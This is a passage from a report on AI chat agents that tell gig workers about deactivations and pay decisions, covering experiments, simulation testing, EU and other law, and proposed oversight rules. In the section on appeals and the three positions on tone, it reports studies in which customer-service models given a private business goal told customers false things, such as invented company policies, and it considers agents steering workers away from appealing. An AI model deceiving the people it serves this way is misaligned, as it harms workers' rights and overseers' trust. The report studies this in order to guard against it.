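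Checking every case in the test after the appeal deadline would require fewer workers but more auditors. The platform could then compare appeal rates among only the wrongly deactivated workers in each group. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take about 385 of these workers per group, or roughly 3,850 deactivated workers per group if one decision in ten is wrong.

The researchers should also ask workers whether they can state the reason for the decision and how to challenge it, and record how long each went without work. If the warm notice left appeals unchanged but made workers feel better treated, that would be a good reason to use it.

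The experiment could harm people. With 2,200 workers per group, 220 of those who got the warm notice would have been wrongly deactivated. If 88 of them appealed instead of 110, the test would have discouraged 22 people from appealing, and a review would have reinstated about 18 of them. The platform should therefore review every unappealed case at the end, restore wrongly blocked accounts and pay those workers for the work they lost. An independent ethics committee should approve the plan and be able to stop the experiment early.

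Consent is difficult because workers who know the test is about tone will read the notice differently. The researchers could explain the test afterwards and let workers withdraw their data. They could also start with small pay disputes, where the platform can recalculate what it owed each worker and pay everyone in full when the test ends.

### Testing the agent on simulated workers

A platform can find some problems without experimenting on anyone. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how DoorDash tests its support chatbot on simulated customers. A language model reads old support transcripts and extracts each customer's story, manner and goal. Another model then plays that customer in a new conversation with the chatbot, while mock software returns made-up order records and refund decisions. Finally, a model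 that staff have checked against their own grading scores the transcript on narrow yes-or-no questions. DoorDash can run more than 200 of these conversations in under five minutes.

Gong and Bamba (2026), in *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots*, describe a missing-food case in which the graders passed the chatbot on empathy but failed it on policy compliance. In another example, a simulated customer asked for an $18 refund to the original payment method, and the chatbot issued credits instead. The chatbot admitted the mistake but said it couldn't reverse the credits. The customer thanked it, asked how to use them and left.

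DoorDash could adapt the system to test whether an agent discourages appeals. It would write scenarios about couriers whose records contain a known error, and matching scenarios in which the decision was correct. Some simulated couriers would describe the error without using the word "appeal". Each scenario would run with a warm agent and a plain one, and the graders would check whether the agent gave the recorded reason, mentioned the review and its deadline, and filed the claim. A warm agent that mentioned the review less often than the plain one would fail the test before it was used with real couriers. DoorDash already lists a pending appeal as a possible test condition, but its published examples involve customers, not couriers.

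This would test what the agent does, but not how many workers give up. In DoorDash's comparison, 46% of 302 simulated conversations escalated, against 44% of 175 real ones. With so few conversations, the true rates could differ by 11 points. The designers also built the simulator to give the chatbot several chances before escalating.

Simulators are especially poor at imitating people who leave a conversation. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At chosen points, a simulator wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest barely helped, because it then made the wrong customers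 lose interest.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same customer service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and tended to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), real users pushed back more after an assistant challenged their position, while the main simulator mostly repeated its request. Other simulators came closer to real users. A company that used the wrong simulator to test an agent's arguments against appealing could badly misjudge how couriers would respond.

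Simulations are better for comparing agents. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,500 simulated complaint scenarios, including some from ride-hailing and delivery customers. It scores how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process and whether the outcome was appropriate, and it records when the customer gave up. In the ride-hailing and delivery scenarios, simulated customers abandoned 3.4% of chats with GPT-5 and 47.7% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Many agents also offered money before they understood the complaint, much like the agent that offered the courier £4. With separate scores, a platform could see whether a warmer agent treated people better without improving the outcome.

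Outsiders could use AI agents to check the steps a worker must take to appeal. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, built an agent that followed the steps for requesting personal data from 456 data brokers and looked for obstacles, such as contradictory instructions. It recognised several kinds of obstruction well, but security checks and incomplete forms often stopped it, and the researchers recommend human oversight. Data brokers' request forms are public, but a deactivated driver's appeal screen is behind a login, so auditors would need real drivers willing to record their screens, or test accounts that the platform agreed to block.

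## What the law requires when a decision reaches a worker by chat

In the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, sets rules on who decides, what the worker learns and how quickly the platform answers a challenge. A platform can choose whether to audit its unappealed decisions or test the wording of its notices.

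The directive's rules on algorithmic management cover everyone who works through a platform in the EU, self-employed or not, wherever the company has its headquarters. They don't cover shop workers whose rosters come from scheduling software. No article deals with chat agents or their sympathetic tone, so each duty has to be interpreted to work out how it applies to them.

The directive's rules apply to systems that a platform uses "to take or support" decisions that significantly affect workers, such as setting the price of a single job, giving access to work or blocking an account. An agent that only tells a worker their account has been blocked neither takes nor supports the decision. An agent that rejects a courier's photo and offers £4 takes a decision, and one that writes a summary that a reviewer relies on probably supports a decision. A platform that gives its agent more powers may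 therefore bring it under these rules, even if the agent's messages to workers are written the same way as before.

### A blocked account in Tallinn

Estonia has already written the directive into its law. If the Leeds driver with two phones lived there, the platform's software could flag the account, but a human would have to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate it. On a plain reading, the platform couldn't let the software block the driver on Friday night and have someone review the case on Monday.

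The directive doesn't specify how closely that person must examine a case. It requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, with the training and authority to override them, and protects those people from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. A manager who punished a reviewer for lifting too many blocks would break that rule. A target of three minutes per case might also discourage reviewers from lifting blocks, without punishing anyone.

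The driver must receive written reasons no later than the day the block takes effect. A typed chat message probably meets this requirement, but a phone call from a voice agent doesn't. The two earlier example notices that cite only "our Community Guidelines" would be hard to defend, and the warmer tone of one would not help.

The platform must also give the driver access to a contact person with the "competence, training and authority" to discuss the facts and reasons behind the decision. A chat agent could arrange that conversation, but a platform that offered only the agent would not comply. If a driver asks for a person and the agent replies, "Staff are busy, so let me look into it," the agent comes close to denying that access, even if the driver agrees.

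The driver can then ask for a review and must get a precise written answer within two weeks. The article is headed "Human review", but its paragraph on reviews doesn't state that a person must carry them out. The heading, the contact person and the rule on human decisions all suggest that a person must, at least for a blocked account. The European Commission reads it that way too, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026), which lists access to human review of significant decisions among the directive's requirements. For a disputed payment, a platform might argue that software can write the answer.

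The article also doesn't require the request to take a particular form. The courier who disputed a complaint without using the word "appeal" has arguably asked for a review, which would start the two weeks. If the agent treats the message as a question, the platform could unknowingly miss a legal deadline.

If a decision infringes the worker's rights, the platform must also correct it within two weeks of making it, or compensate the worker if it can't. Suppose the platform blocks the driver on 1 March and the driver requests a review on 11 March. The platform has until 25 March to answer, but any correction was due by 15 March. A platform that looks for mistakes only after someone appeals may therefore miss the correction deadline.

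Neither the directive's article on written reasons nor its longer list of information that platforms must give workers requires a notice to mention the right to a review. A chat agent could therefore give the true reason for a block without telling the worker about that right. National laws can require more.

### A low fare and a withheld payment

The same article covers pay, and it gives workers more than the contact link that drivers usually get for pay questions. A driver can demand an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, which would include Wednesday's lower fare. The explanation can be oral or written. A chat agent could give it if it had access to the actual reason, but a general remark about demand would not be enough.

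The driver can also ask for a review of the fare. A quiet week is harder to challenge, because the driver has no single decision to point to.

The directive requires a platform that refuses to pay for finished work to give written reasons without being asked. The courier whose £8 is on hold would probably be entitled to them, though a platform might call the hold a delay instead of a refusal. If the platform was wrong to withhold the money, it must pay the worker and take steps to avoid repeating the mistake, including changing the software if necessary. On Mechanical Turk, by contrast, complaints could improve the system without getting the complainant paid.

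Some self-employed workers may have no right to these explanations, reasons and reviews, because the article that grants them excludes "business users". A 2019 EU regulation uses that term for those who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary in the course of their trade or profession. A freelance cleaner who finds clients through an app could well be one.

Uber drivers may not be business users under the 2019 regulation, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that an Uber service in Barcelona provided transport and was not simply an online intermediary. The regulation gives business users separate rights to reasons and a complaints procedure. The rule that a person must make any decision to block an account has no exception for business users.

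Data protection authorities can enforce these articles with fines up to the EU data protection maximum of €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Courts can order the platform to disclose evidence. Workers can also ask a platform to send their work data, including ratings, directly to a third party. That right might let a union in Estonia avoid the failed data transfers that Drivers Union had with FareShare.

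### Data about a worker's mood

The directive bans platforms from using automated systems to process "any personal data on the emotional or psychological state" of a worker, or to infer that state from other data. The ban covers any automated system that takes or supports decisions affecting workers "in any manner", not just systems that make major decisions. It has no exception for safety or consent.

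This could make some expressions of sympathy unlawful. An agent that detects anger, labels the chat "distressed" and changes its tone is processing information about the driver's mood, whereas one that opens every refusal with the same sentence of regret is not. Lyft's practice of sending "situations needing empathy" to staff might also cause legal trouble in the EU, although it would help drivers, because software has to recognise the distress first.

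The ban is hard to apply when a driver types, "I'm desperate, I can't pay my rent." The platform didn't seek this information, and an agent can't answer the message without processing it. A court could read the ban strictly and require platforms to keep such messages away from any system that affects the driver's work. It could also hold that the ban doesn't cover replying to what someone volunteers. The second reading seems more sensible, but it would still not allow the platform to store "desperate" as a label and use it later, for instance to guess which drivers will accept a low settlement.

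### Four countries met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect.

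*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions expect some governments to use the change to weaken existing labour law. The directive forbids governments to use it as grounds for reducing the general level of protection.

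A directive binds governments, not companies, so a driver in Berlin normally can't sue a platform for breaking it until Germany passes a law to implement it, although German courts should interpret existing law to fit the directive where they can. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that implement a directive late, but the money doesn't go to the workers who went without protection. In 2025 the court ordered Germany to pay €34 million for being late with a directive on whistleblowers.

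### When a person's approval is only symbolic

Drivers in late countries can still use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which applies to companies directly. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law allows them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. If it relies on a law, that law sets the safeguards instead.

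Because of the word "solely", a company might try to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed this argument in April 2023 in three linked judgments on Uber and its rival Ola, known as the "Robo-Firing case".

*Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the part of the ruling about deactivation. Uber had permanently removed four drivers for alleged fraud, and its messages to three of them gave no details. Uber said that its software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision under internal protocols that required them to consider facts beyond the software's output.

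A lower court had found this sufficient in 2021. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that the judges relied on Uber's statement that both employees had to agree, and concluded that there had been "meaningful human intervention". The appeal court asked for evidence of what the employees had done. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that the risk team worked in Kraków and had no personal contact with the drivers. Uber could not cite any case in which the team had phoned a blocked driver before deciding. The court ruled in favour of three of the drivers, and the barrister Turner (2023) quotes its finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

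The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver in person before the deactivation, which nobody disputed. The court therefore found it plausible that a person had really been involved. The interview was the main difference between this lawful decision and the three unlawful ones, which involved the same company, software and risk team.

Uber lost because it couldn't show what the two employees behind the screen had contributed. The court did not rule that such a review can never be enough. According to BDK Advokati, the reviewer must be competent and authorised to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and give the driver a real chance to respond beforehand. This is stricter than the definition of human review used so far, because the company must also be able to prove that the review took place.

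A chat agent could help a company meet this standard or make it easier to fake compliance. Suppose the agent asks the driver about the second phone and collects the receipt, and a reviewer reads both before deciding. The transcript and the time the reviewer spent on it would be good evidence of a real review. But if the reviewer approves 240 of the agent's recommendations in an eight-hour shift, one every two minutes, the same records would suggest that the review was symbolic. No court appears to have decided whether an interview by an agent can replace the personal interview that led the court to rule for Uber in the fourth case.

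An agent's recommendation might itself count as the decision. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) discusses the case of Schufa, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice argued in March 2023 that the score itself is an automated decision if lenders consistently draw "strongly" on it, and the court broadly agreed that December. Schufa and the lenders were separate companies, so the ruling may not apply to two teams within Uber. If it did, a platform whose staff nearly always followed the agent's recommendations would have trouble arguing that the staff made the decision.

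### How much of the reason the company must reveal

The drivers had also asked how the companies' software worked. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a legal commentary on the three judgments, lists the matching of drivers with passengers, upfront fares and fraud scores among the systems in dispute. The court largely granted the requests. Uber and Ola had to disclose the factors behind a decision and how much each counted at an aggregate level, and the information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for it. Metikoš argues that the court was requiring the companies to explain the decision, not only to describe the system.

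The companies objected that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court accepted that they could withhold some details but found a complete refusal disproportionate. According to WageIndicator, Ola also could not satisfy a request for machine-readable data by sending PDF files. A chat agent that reads a driver's records aloud one trip at a time would probably not satisfy such a request either.

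Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to decisions that software makes alone, even though an Austrian regulator had granted a request in 2020 about a partly automated decision. Under the court's reading, when a company adds a real human reviewer, the driver gains a fairer decision but loses the right to learn how the software contributed to it. The Platform Work Directive avoids this problem by also covering decisions that software supports.

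The drivers won their case but still did not get their answers. In October 2023, more than two years after the first ruling, the Amsterdam District Court had to decide whether Uber's explanation was good enough, and found that Uber had not complied with the order in the case of two drivers. Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, according to the drivers' union ADCU, which had backed the case. Few drivers could pursue a case that far over a blocked account, and none would do so over an £11 fare.

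### The €825 million fine

Regulators can act for many drivers at once. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low, and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about this. Uber has since stopped the practices.

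*Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". This makes the case simpler than the Amsterdam one, where the parties argued over how much the employees did.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and that its suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number excludes temporary suspensions and other years.

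Drivers have made a similar argument about pay. Rechtspraak, the website of the Dutch courts, has published a 2026 class action claim that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates trips. The claimants argue that drivers don't know which data Uber uses, what it concludes from them or how those conclusions affect their income. If they win, platforms might have to offer human review of fares in every EU country, even those that haven't adopted the directive. The effect would also depend on whether a court considers a single fare serious enough for Article 22, or only the pattern of fares over months.

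### Telling workers that they are talking to a machine

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, also applies to shops and offices. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide a chat agent have had to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent called "Uber Assistant" might not need a notice, but one called "Jamie" with a photo of a face would. The Act doesn't require the agent to tell workers whether it can change a decision or reach someone who can, though most of them would find that more useful.

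Since February 2025, the Act has also banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count the way a person types as biometric data, but not what they write. A voice agent that infers anger from a warehouse worker's tone would probably break the ban, while a text agent that recognises the word "desperate" would not.

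The directive's ban is wider for platform workers in the EU because it covers any personal data about their emotions. A shop worker who types to an HR chatbot is protected only by the narrower ban and general privacy law.

The Act also classes as high-risk any AI system meant for decisions on working conditions, promotion or dismissal, for assigning tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, or for monitoring performance. Employers that use such a system will have to tell workers about it and assign competent people to oversee it. Workers will be able to ask what role it played in a decision that significantly affects them.

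These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as the disclosure rule. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for employment systems. An agent like Luna, which recommended that Andon Labs dismiss an employee, would probably be high-risk in the EU, while a chat agent that only explains shift rules probably would not.

### Rules outside the EU

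The drivers in London and Leeds come under British law, which kept the GDPR after Brexit but has since loosened Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies can let software make most decisions alone, but they must still inform the person, consider their side and provide human intervention on request. A British platform could therefore block the Leeds driver automatically, as long as a person reviews the case when the driver objects. Asking for a review matters much more here than in Tallinn, and so does anything in a chat that discourages the driver from asking.

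Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance, in force since January 2025, deals with this most directly. It covers couriers and other app workers, while a separate Washington State law covers ride-hailing drivers. Companies must normally give 14 days' notice of a deactivation, state the reasons and provide the records behind it. When a worker challenges the decision, the company has 14 days to respond with a written statement, certified by someone with the authority to reinstate the worker. A chat agent could draft the statement, but a named employee would be accountable for it and so would have some reason to read the file.

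California requires far less. Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, treats app-based drivers as independent contractors if companies meet certain conditions. A company can end a driver's contract only for reasons listed in the contract, and it must provide an appeals process. The measure doesn't specify who decides an appeal, how quickly, or what evidence the driver sees. Its wording would allow a chat agent to hear and reject an appeal without human review. Uber promises that a person evaluates each appeal, but a company can change a promise more easily than a law.

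Since February 2025, Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, has been able to order a platform to restore a worker's account after an unfair deactivation, if the worker had worked through the platform regularly for at least six months. A government code sets out a fair process for deactivations, including written reasons and a chance to respond.

Workers normally have only 21 days to apply to the tribunal. If an agent tells a driver that many people regain access within a few weeks, the driver could wait until the deadline has passed, even if the statement is true and well meant. The driver might argue that the chat justified a late application, but would need a copy of the chat.

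The ILO's 2026 convention on platform work may eventually extend such rights to countries that have none. Simet and Bacciarelli call it a much-needed global floor and urge governments to ratify it. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them, so this one could not yet bind any country in December 2026.

The table lists what each rule demands and where a chat agent could still make a difference.

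| Rule | Duty | What chat delivery leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, account decisions | A human being decides to restrict, suspend or terminate | How closely that person must look at an agent's recommendation |
| Platform Work Directive, reasons | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect | Whether the agent mentions the right to a review |
| Platform Work Directive, contact person | Access to a trained person with authority | How far an agent may delay or divert a request for that person |
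| Platform Work Directive, review | A precise written answer within two weeks | Whether an informal chat message counts as a request |
| Platform Work Directive, emotional data | No automated processing of data on a worker's emotional state | Whether an agent may respond to distress that the worker mentions |
| GDPR Article 22 | No serious decision by software alone, with limited exceptions | Whether an interview by an agent counts as hearing the driver |
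| AI Act, disclosure | People must know that they are dealing with AI | Whether the agent can change the decision |
| AI Act, emotions at work | No inferring emotions from biometric data | Analysis of what workers type |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Human intervention on request after an automated decision | Whether the agent discourages the request |
| Seattle ordinance | Notice, reasons, records and a response certified by someone able to reinstate | Whether that person does more than sign the agent's draft |
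| Proposition 22 | Listed grounds for termination and an appeals process | Whether an agent can decide the appeal alone |
| Australian deactivation rules | A fair process and access to a tribunal | Whether a reassuring chat uses up the 21 days |

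## What oversight of these chat agents should require

Existing law mostly covers the decision, the reasons for it and its review, and lets the company decide how the agent conducts the conversation. Nine requirements could fill that gap. The most important are specific reasons, the option to appeal in the first message, and a person who can reverse the decision, each of which matters more than the agent's tone.

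### Who decided, and on what evidence

The agent should tell the worker who or what made the decision and say so if it can't change the outcome. Otherwise a driver may spend an hour pleading with a program that has no power over the account. The Indian gig workers interviewed for *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* believed that people were making decisions that software in fact made. To check compliance, an inspector could use a test account to ask the agent whether it can lift a block, then compare the answer with the agent's actual permissions.

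There may be no single decision-maker when software flags an account and an employee then approves the block, but the message can describe both steps. If the company's records don't show who reviewed the case, that is a more serious problem than a badly worded message. *Empathy and the Human-Moment Gaps of AI Chatbots* (2026) recommends that chatbots admit the limits of their empathy and link to a person. A platform's agent could state the limits of its powers in the same way.

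The agent should also give specific reasons and evidence before any sympathy, so that the worker knows what to dispute. Auditors could test this by showing a sample of notices to someone outside the company and asking what evidence would prove each one wrong. A notice fails if that person can't tell. Companies can meet this standard. Uber's *Seattle deactivations notice of rights* already promises workers covered by the city's law access to all the records Uber relied on.

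Putting reasons first may feel cold. In *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of empathy in conversations with AI, users disliked it when the agent offered solutions before acknowledging their feelings. The agent hadn't caused those users' problems, but the finding is still a fair reason to let one sentence of regret come first, as in the fourth Leeds notice, as long as the reasons follow in the same message.

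Fraud and customers' privacy raise harder problems, since companies withhold details to avoid helping fraudsters or exposing riders who complain. But according to Yoon-Hendricks, many of the 16 drivers in the Seattle study's focus groups had lost access over complaints that the researchers called fabricated, retaliatory or racially motivated. Bhairavi Desai, who heads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, told Wishnia that drivers should know the charges and be able to defend themselves.

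Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, proposes that workers and regulators see the reasons for significant decisions, while client information and commercially sensitive details stay private. For a fraud flag, the company could disclose the two logins but not the scoring formula. For a complaint, it could disclose the allegation and the date. If even the date would identify the customer, a representative who has agreed to keep the details confidential could read the complaint on the driver's behalf.

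### An appeal in the first message

The first message should include a button that files an appeal and state the deadline for appealing. This protects drivers who don't know they can appeal or who wait too long. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* proposes a similar "Deactivation Card" that shows the evidence and has a "Start Appeal" button. Inspectors can check compliance by counting the steps between the notice and a filed appeal.

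An easier appeal could be worth the cost of reviewing the extra weak appeals that companies will say it invites. On the invented platform, 1,400 people appealed and reviewers reinstated 400. Suppose a one-step appeal doubled both good and bad appeals. At £10 a review, the extra 1,400 appeals would cost £14,000 and restore another 400 accounts, or £35 per account. A full-time driver could lose more than that in a day of deactivation. Fraudsters would gain little, since filing an appeal doesn't unblock an account.

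The company should also forbid the agent to argue against appealing. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) suggests that an agent may do so even if nobody has told it to. The researchers tested 18 models as customer service agents in areas such as refunds, security deposits and insurance claims. They asked each model a neutral question to confirm that it knew what the customer was entitled to, then gave it a private business goal that favoured refusing, without telling it to lie.

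On average, the models made false statements in about a quarter of the cases where the customer had a valid claim. Three models, including GPT-5.5, never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in more than half. The most common false statement was an invented company policy. The customers were simulated, and no case involved a worker, but a courier asking about withheld pay is in much the same position. A platform could add this test to the simulated chats with its own agent.

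A total ban on discouraging appeals could hurt some workers. If a driver's inspection certificate has expired, the quickest way back to work is to upload a new one. The agent should be free to explain that, because it is a fact about the case that the driver can check. The agent shouldn't predict the driver's chances, mention how busy the reviewers are or suggest waiting. A driver who wants an opinion on their chances can ask a union or, as some already do, their own chatbot.

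### A person who can reverse the decision

According to *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, workers use chat support more than any other feature, but it handles penalties, deactivations and missing payouts poorly. After the pandemic, Indian platforms sharply cut the local staff workers used to approach. The workers wanted a person to take over difficult cases within a fixed time.

The person who reviews an appeal needs the authority to reverse the decision and no reason to avoid using it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. A recruiting director said the AI's recommendation became the starting point: "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." A reviewer who has to explain only disagreements will tend to agree with the software. Companies should therefore require the same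 written explanation whether a reviewer upholds or reverses a decision. Regulators can then look at how often reviewers disagree with the agent and how long they spend on each case.

The main objection to human review is cost, and software can handle some appeals well. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) describes a system that has judged appeals from blocked sellers on an e-commerce site since January 2026. It matched the human checkers in 132 of its first 136 cases and never reinstated a seller they kept blocked. But the published figures imply that it would have rejected one of the 48 sellers the checkers reinstated. Where they disagreed, the checkers had used tools the system lacked, such as physical stock checks.

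These results support a rule that software may grant appeals but only a person may reject them. Under that rule, the system could have reinstated 47 sellers immediately and left the other 89 cases to staff. The rule would save money, though the evidence comes from only 136 cases, which involved sellers rather than couriers.

Some workers would rather deal with a machine than with a rude or absent manager. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), workers thought an AI stand-in could give them access to their bosses and cushion conflicts, although one manager feared it would "build an imaginary wall". A user in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) liked a chatbot for offering "No pressure, no judgment." Workers who prefer the agent should be able to do everything through it, including appeal. The human reviewer only has to read the case and be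 available to workers who ask.

Companies may also want to exclude the most serious accusations from appeal. Under an agreement described in Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*, Uber and the drivers' representatives have 30 days to settle an appeal informally. After that, Uber must show just cause, and a third party can resolve the dispute. Drivers can't use this process if Uber removed them for assault, harassment, fraud or driving under the influence. The exclusion spares customers a hearing, but it leaves out drivers whom customers have falsely accused. A platform could keep accused drivers offline while a person reviews the case, which would protect customers and still give the drivers an appeal.

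### A copy of the chat, and promises that count

Workers should get the transcript of every chat and be able to send it to a representative. Without it, a driver can't prove that the agent gave the wrong deadline or advised waiting. *FareShare* notes that platforms often cite privacy and trade secrets when they withhold data from labour organisers. Neither objection is convincing for the chat, because the worker has already seen it all. The company may have to redact details that identify a customer from any internal notes. It should still disclose how it labelled the chat, since the label shows whether it treated an appeal as a question. Inspectors can check all this by requesting transcripts for test accounts.

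A transcript also makes it possible to hold the company to its agent's promises. If the agent tells a courier that the weekend bonus covers cancelled orders, the company should pay that bonus. Ng and colleagues told the service agents in their simulated complaints that any promise would count as a company commitment, and to promise refunds only when the record supported them. An auditor could compare promises in a sample of chats with what the company later paid.

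Some workers will try to trick the agent into promising £10,000, so the rule should cover only promises that a reasonable worker would believe. Companies can also limit what the agent may offer. They might respond to the rule by making their agents vaguer, but a vague agent would fail the requirement to give specific reasons, so the two rules work best together.

### Audits and targets

A company should check a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed and publish the results with its appeal and overturn rates. Otherwise it can treat the lack of an appeal as agreement. Colorado already requires ride-hailing companies to report deactivations periodically, according to *FareShare*. A regulator could recheck some of the sampled cases to see whether the company judged them honestly.

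The best objection to publishing these figures is that they will mislead people, because an overturn rate alone doesn't show how accurate a company's decisions are. Companies should therefore publish an estimate of the share of unappealed decisions that were wrong next to the overturn rate, and report cases of expired paperwork separately from disputed accusations. Small platforms could share an independent auditor to reduce the cost.

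A company also should not reward the agent or its team for closing disputes, including disputes that end because the worker gives up. Inspectors would need to see staff bonus schemes, the agent's instructions, the goals used to train it, and any contract that pays a supplier for each resolved chat.

In research on lying by AI agents, a business goal in the instructions was enough to make many models lie. But in small-scale experiments, further training that favoured the company didn't make them lie significantly more often, while training for honesty made them lie less. So companies should check the agent's instructions first, and can also choose a model that stays honest under pressure.

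Managers can still set speed targets, which they will say are needed to keep queues from growing and hurting workers. But they should measure the time until the worker gets the right outcome, using audited cases, and leave closing time out of bonuses.

### Three positions on tone

The first position is to keep management messages neutral, which the evidence on accuracy gives some support. In tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, cold-trained models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones in 79% of the comparisons. However, critics attribute much of the warm models' extra error to the training data, and a company can avoid most of it by using fixed text for the reasons it gives workers.

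A better argument for neutrality is that if warmth makes workers more trusting, it could make false explanations more effective. In the study of lying agents, the researchers varied how much simulated customers trusted the agent. For the 11 models that lied most, trust hardly changed the frequency of lying, but about 18% of lies succeeded with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones. The researchers programmed the customers to check claims less when they trusted the agent, so this result doesn't measure how people behave.

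Neutral messages do not guarantee that people will object to a bad decision, since workers in the Minecraft factory accepted lower pay from a blunt program. A worker who is already miserable may also need some kindness to keep reading.

The second position allows warmth under conditions. The agent could express regret if the same message gave the reasons and the appeal button and didn't imply help the agent couldn't provide. The company would also have to show that the warm version was as accurate as a plain one and mentioned appeals as often. *Empathy and the Human-Moment Gaps of AI Chatbots* recommends monitoring complaints and user feedback for signs that the chatbot's empathy is replacing contact with people. These conditions take more work to check than a ban on warmth, but checking them would identify agents that mislead workers, whether warm or cold.

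The third position requires chat agents to be courteous. This appeals to workers who have put up with rude managers, but courtesy is hard to define in law, and in the United States a rule requiring it might not survive a court challenge. Uber and Instacart argued that Seattle's law on deactivating app workers compels speech because it makes them put their deactivation policies in writing and restricts what those policies can contain. In *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), the Ninth Circuit declined to block the law, holding that it regulates deactivations, which are conduct, and affects speech only incidentally. The court also noted that the companies don't have to agree with the rules and may tell workers that the city imposed them.

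One of the three judges dissented in part, finding that the written policy requirement does compel speech and that the companies had raised serious questions. A law that made companies express concern would be much harder to defend because it would regulate what they say. A company would also struggle to tell a driver that the city required its expression of concern without making that concern seem insincere.

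Allowing chat agents to be warm under certain conditions is the best of the three options. Regulators can then enforce rules on content and leave tone to companies, which have their own reasons to be polite. For refusals and blocked accounts, a fixed message with at most one sentence of regret would be a sensible default.

### Pay, schedules and blocked accounts

All nine requirements fit deactivation, where the stakes are highest and there is a clear decision to review. For pay, workers don't need written reasons with every fare, but the agent should explain a fare when asked and give reasons unprompted when the company withholds money. Software can recalculate the amounts for everyone.

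Scheduling needs a different kind of appeal, since one bad shift may mean little. A restaurant worker interviewed by Lee and colleagues wanted to know why the software always put the same colleague at the bar. To answer, the company would have to show how it had assigned work over several weeks. Lee and colleagues also recommend letting workers challenge such patterns together. For a driver who gradually gets fewer offers, Wang suggests keeping records that link changes in eligibility or ranking to dates and to the work available at the time. A reviewer could then distinguish the software's effects from a drop in demand.

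| Decision | What to adapt | Who should enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Reasons on request, and unprompted for withheld pay; audits by recalculation | A labour agency that can order repayment for everyone affected |
| Scheduling | Records over weeks or months; a supervisor who can change the roster; group challenges | A labour inspectorate, with unions or elected staff representatives |
| Deactivation | All nine requirements in full | A labour agency for the process, and an arbitrator or tribunal for individual cases |

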